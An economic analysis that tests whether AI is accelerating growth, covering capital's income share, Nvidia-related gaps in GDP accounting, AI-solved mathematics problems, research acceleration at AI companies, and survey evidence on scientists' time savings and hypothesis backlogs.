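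The official figures for 2025 also allow a rough check on capital's share of income. Capital grew by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%, for a weighted average of 1.7%. This implies a weight on capital of about 0.6/1.6, or 38%, though with rounding it could be anywhere from 31% to 44%. On Nordhaus's trend, the share would have been about 45% by then. He defined capital income more broadly, so the comparison can't show whether the trend has stopped, but the share is far below 80%.

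Output grew by 2.6% in the same year, so the ratio of capital to output rose by only about 0.1%. One year can't establish a trend, but there is no sign yet of the rapid rise that the model requires.

Information capital's share has probably risen. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (reported in Fortune, 2025).

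Furman's figure measures spending on machines, not what the machines help people produce. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other sectors. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that these imports offset part of the investment when statisticians calculate GDP.

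The elasticity of substitution is as uncertain as before. Newer estimates for research range from zero to well above one, and they cover too little of the economy to settle the matter.

### Nvidia's missing income

Part of the import problem is an accounting error. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that American GDP leaves out most of the value Nvidia adds by designing chips.

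Suppose Nvidia pays a factory in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre then buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States, and foreign companies have added $20,000. GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports, so the accounts should look like the middle column.

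| Entry | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The export goes unrecorded because customs records cover only goods that cross the American border, and Nvidia sells its chips while they are still overseas. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for its designs, so no export of intellectual property is recorded either. Taiwan's statisticians follow the international rules and correctly leave the income out of Taiwan's GDP, so it is missing from measured world output too.

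Apple's income mostly avoids this problem because Apple imports its phones at the factory's price and adds its markup when it sells them in the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that the error has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is large compared with the latest quarter's growth of 1.5%, but it makes little difference to Nordhaus's test. Even if all the missing growth counted as productivity, TFP growth in 2025 would rise from 0.8% to 1.1% or 1.2%, still slightly below the average for 2000–07.

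If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the error will increase, and measured GDP growth will be almost two percentage points too low by the end of 2028. That could hide a real acceleration of the same size.

Gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, does include Nvidia's American income. INDmoney's *US GDP Growth Slows to 1.5%* puts GDI growth at 2.2% in the same report. But GDI also has errors, partly because people understate their income to the tax authorities. In early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP, even though it includes income that GDP leaves out. Nvidia therefore can't explain the whole difference in growth.

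### Could better AI be missing from GDP?

A larger gap may come from the quality of AI itself. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, roughly 0.8% of GDP. They find that its quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,600% a year, mostly because of better algorithms.

Growth of 2,600% is a 27-fold increase, which has a natural logarithm of 3.3. Multiplying this by a share of 0.8% gives a contribution to growth of about 2.6 percentage points. On this measure, AI would already have more than doubled the American economy's growth rate.

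But this calculation treats halving the computing power an algorithm needs as if it doubled the value users receive. A lawyer whose AI system becomes 27 times as efficient doesn't get 27 times as much useful legal work from it. So although the adjustment is a good measure of how fast AI technology is improving, it is a poor measure of how much users benefit.

Nordhaus's last test suggests that if businesses were getting much more from AI than the statistics show, their own productivity should be growing faster. There is little sign of this so far, though firms expect some gains. Nearly 750 executives surveyed by the Atlanta Federal Reserve expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 3% in 2026, according to INDmoney, but their forecasts of revenue and employment implied only 1.9%.

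### How much warning would the tests give?

Economy-wide data might not reveal a threshold before the economy crosses it. In Nordhaus's example, cutting the number of pilots on a plane from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. In the models of automated research, growth can also stay almost normal for decades while a few tasks still need people.

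Nordhaus expected a singularity to "flash warning signals" as it approached, because capital's share of income has to rise before growth explodes. How long the warning lasts depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and on how quickly machines improve.

In his model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity. Effective capital is the capital stock adjusted for quality improvements. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. At an elasticity of 1.25 the power is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 6<sup>5</sup>, or nearly 7,800. At an elasticity of 2, it must rise only 36-fold.

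The table shows how long this takes if the workforce is constant and the capital stock grows by 4% a year.

| Elasticity | Capital improves 10% a year | Capital improves 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 67 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 27 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 17 years | 5 years |

These times are slightly too long because investment would speed up as output grew. Computers improved by more than 50% a year between 1985 and 2006, but most of the capital stock is not computers.

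The reply to the objection is therefore partly right. A rise of 40 points in eight years would be easy to see, so capital's share should give some warning. But extrapolating a slow trend to 2100, as Nordhaus did, assumes that future machines will replace people no more easily than past ones. If AI raised the elasticity from 1.25 to 2, the warning period could shrink from decades to a few years.

### Solved problems in mathematics

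More direct evidence comes from research itself, and the largest change is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and no more than four had been solved in any earlier year.

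*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study by AI Impacts, used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate that half of all notable conjectures remain open after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 0.35% of a list, or one problem in 300, in six months. The recent rate is about 90 times as high. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that lists of remembered conjectures are biased, but no plausible bias would account for a factor of 90.

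djbinder found no evidence that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

These counts measure how many old questions AI can settle, which isn't quite the same as how fast mathematics advances. Mathematicians built up the list over generations, and AI is working through it quickly. A passage on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog compares this to mining a nonrenewable resource and warns that good open problems could become scarce. If AI settles 32% of the remaining problems on a list every six months, half the list is gone in 11 months and nearly all of it in five years. After that, progress would depend on how quickly people and AI systems could find new questions worth answering.

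Some counts of discoveries also include old results that were only recently recorded. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

Counts of successes also don't show how often AI fails. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it attempted before the company announced a set of results in 2026. A list of problems fixed in advance shows failures as well as successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a list of 50 unsolved problems whose answers a computer program can check. By August 2026, according to Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of them, mostly less interesting ones. The share solved on djbinder's list is much higher,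 which may reflect progress since August as well as the different choice of problems.

Solving open mathematics problems with AI is cheap even if most attempts fail. Finding ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If 1% to 5% of attempts succeed and failures cost as much as successes, ten solutions take 200 to 1,000 attempts and cost $40,000 to $200,000. One mathematician's salary for a year or so could cover that.

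### AI research at Google and OpenAI

AI companies find it much harder to show that AI has sped up their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although it also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

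A month later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build their successors.

Both accounts can be true. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research input to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply a large part of the extra input while the capability index rose no faster than before. The October report is better evidence on acceleration because it compares the speed of progress from the whole research process with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about the causes of progress.

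Counting new models is a poor substitute for such a comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had begun to cite its rapid release of smaller Flash models, four in 106 days, as a sign of self-improvement. Over the same period, Google did not release its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, expected in June, because internal versions didn't improve enough on Flash.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and AI agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI concludes that agents are speeding up research "meaningfully", but expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

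A rough calculation suggests that a fixed supply of chips would limit the gains from AI agents' work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research labour would have risen 4.1-fold. Suppose salaries are a third of research costs and computing power is the rest. With the supply of chips unchanged, total research input would rise by only 34% if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were 0.5, and by 60% if it were one.

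The real gain from agents is probably smaller, because they still need a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. The rise in experiments is partly due to OpenAI's computing power, which grew significantly over the same period.

The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of progress. Newsroom Test's *AI is already building AI* (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic, another AI company, were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25. This doesn't imply that Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. If it once took half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast would shorten the project by 44%.

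### Time saved and ideas left untested

The best evidence for science more broadly is a survey of 637 American and British scientists. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half of the scientists used AI every day and that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average.

A scientist who saves 7 hours in a 40-hour week does the same work in 33 hours, so they could do about 21% more in a full week. This is an upper estimate of the gain in research, because saving scientists' time doesn't make a cell culture grow faster or a trial finish sooner.

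A gain of this size would not be detectable in the productivity statistics. If research input rose by 21% everywhere, TFP growth of 1% a year would at first rise to 1.21%. TFP growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so it would take about 110 years of data to separate the two rates by two standard errors, and the extra growth would fade long before then.

In the same survey, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the main new problem for science.

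A list of hypotheses can get longer without science getting faster. If AI makes it easy to produce ideas that aren't worth testing, the backlog will grow even if laboratories have all the capacity they need. A count of confirmed results would distinguish faster science from a surplus of poor ideas, but the survey measures only the backlog.

### Do the differences between fields fit the bottleneck account?

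The bottleneck account predicts this order of fields. Mathematics needs little besides thinking and computing power, and it has sped up enormously. AI research also needs large experiments, and Google has found no significant acceleration there despite heavy use of AI. In laboratory sciences, ideas are piling up faster than many scientists can test them.

But the measures can't be compared precisely, because a count of solved problems, an index of AI capability and a survey of backlogs have no common unit. Mathematics also started with a long list of famous unsolved problems that AI could work on all at once, while AI developers have no such list.

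Differences in AI's abilities could also produce much the same order. AI may be better at mathematics than at other research, because a computer can check its answers and developers can use those checks to train it. If so, AI research and laboratory science have sped up less because AI isn't yet good enough at them, and they would catch up as it improved, even without more chips or laboratories.

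The growing backlogs are evidence that weak AI is not the only problem in laboratory science. If it were, scientists would be short of good ideas rather than the means to test them. The two explanations are harder to separate in AI research. Agents still need frequent human help there, which suggests that AI's abilities are part of the limit.

There is also evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Almost at once, researchers increased their use of computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. They would have had less reason to shift it if they had chips to spare.
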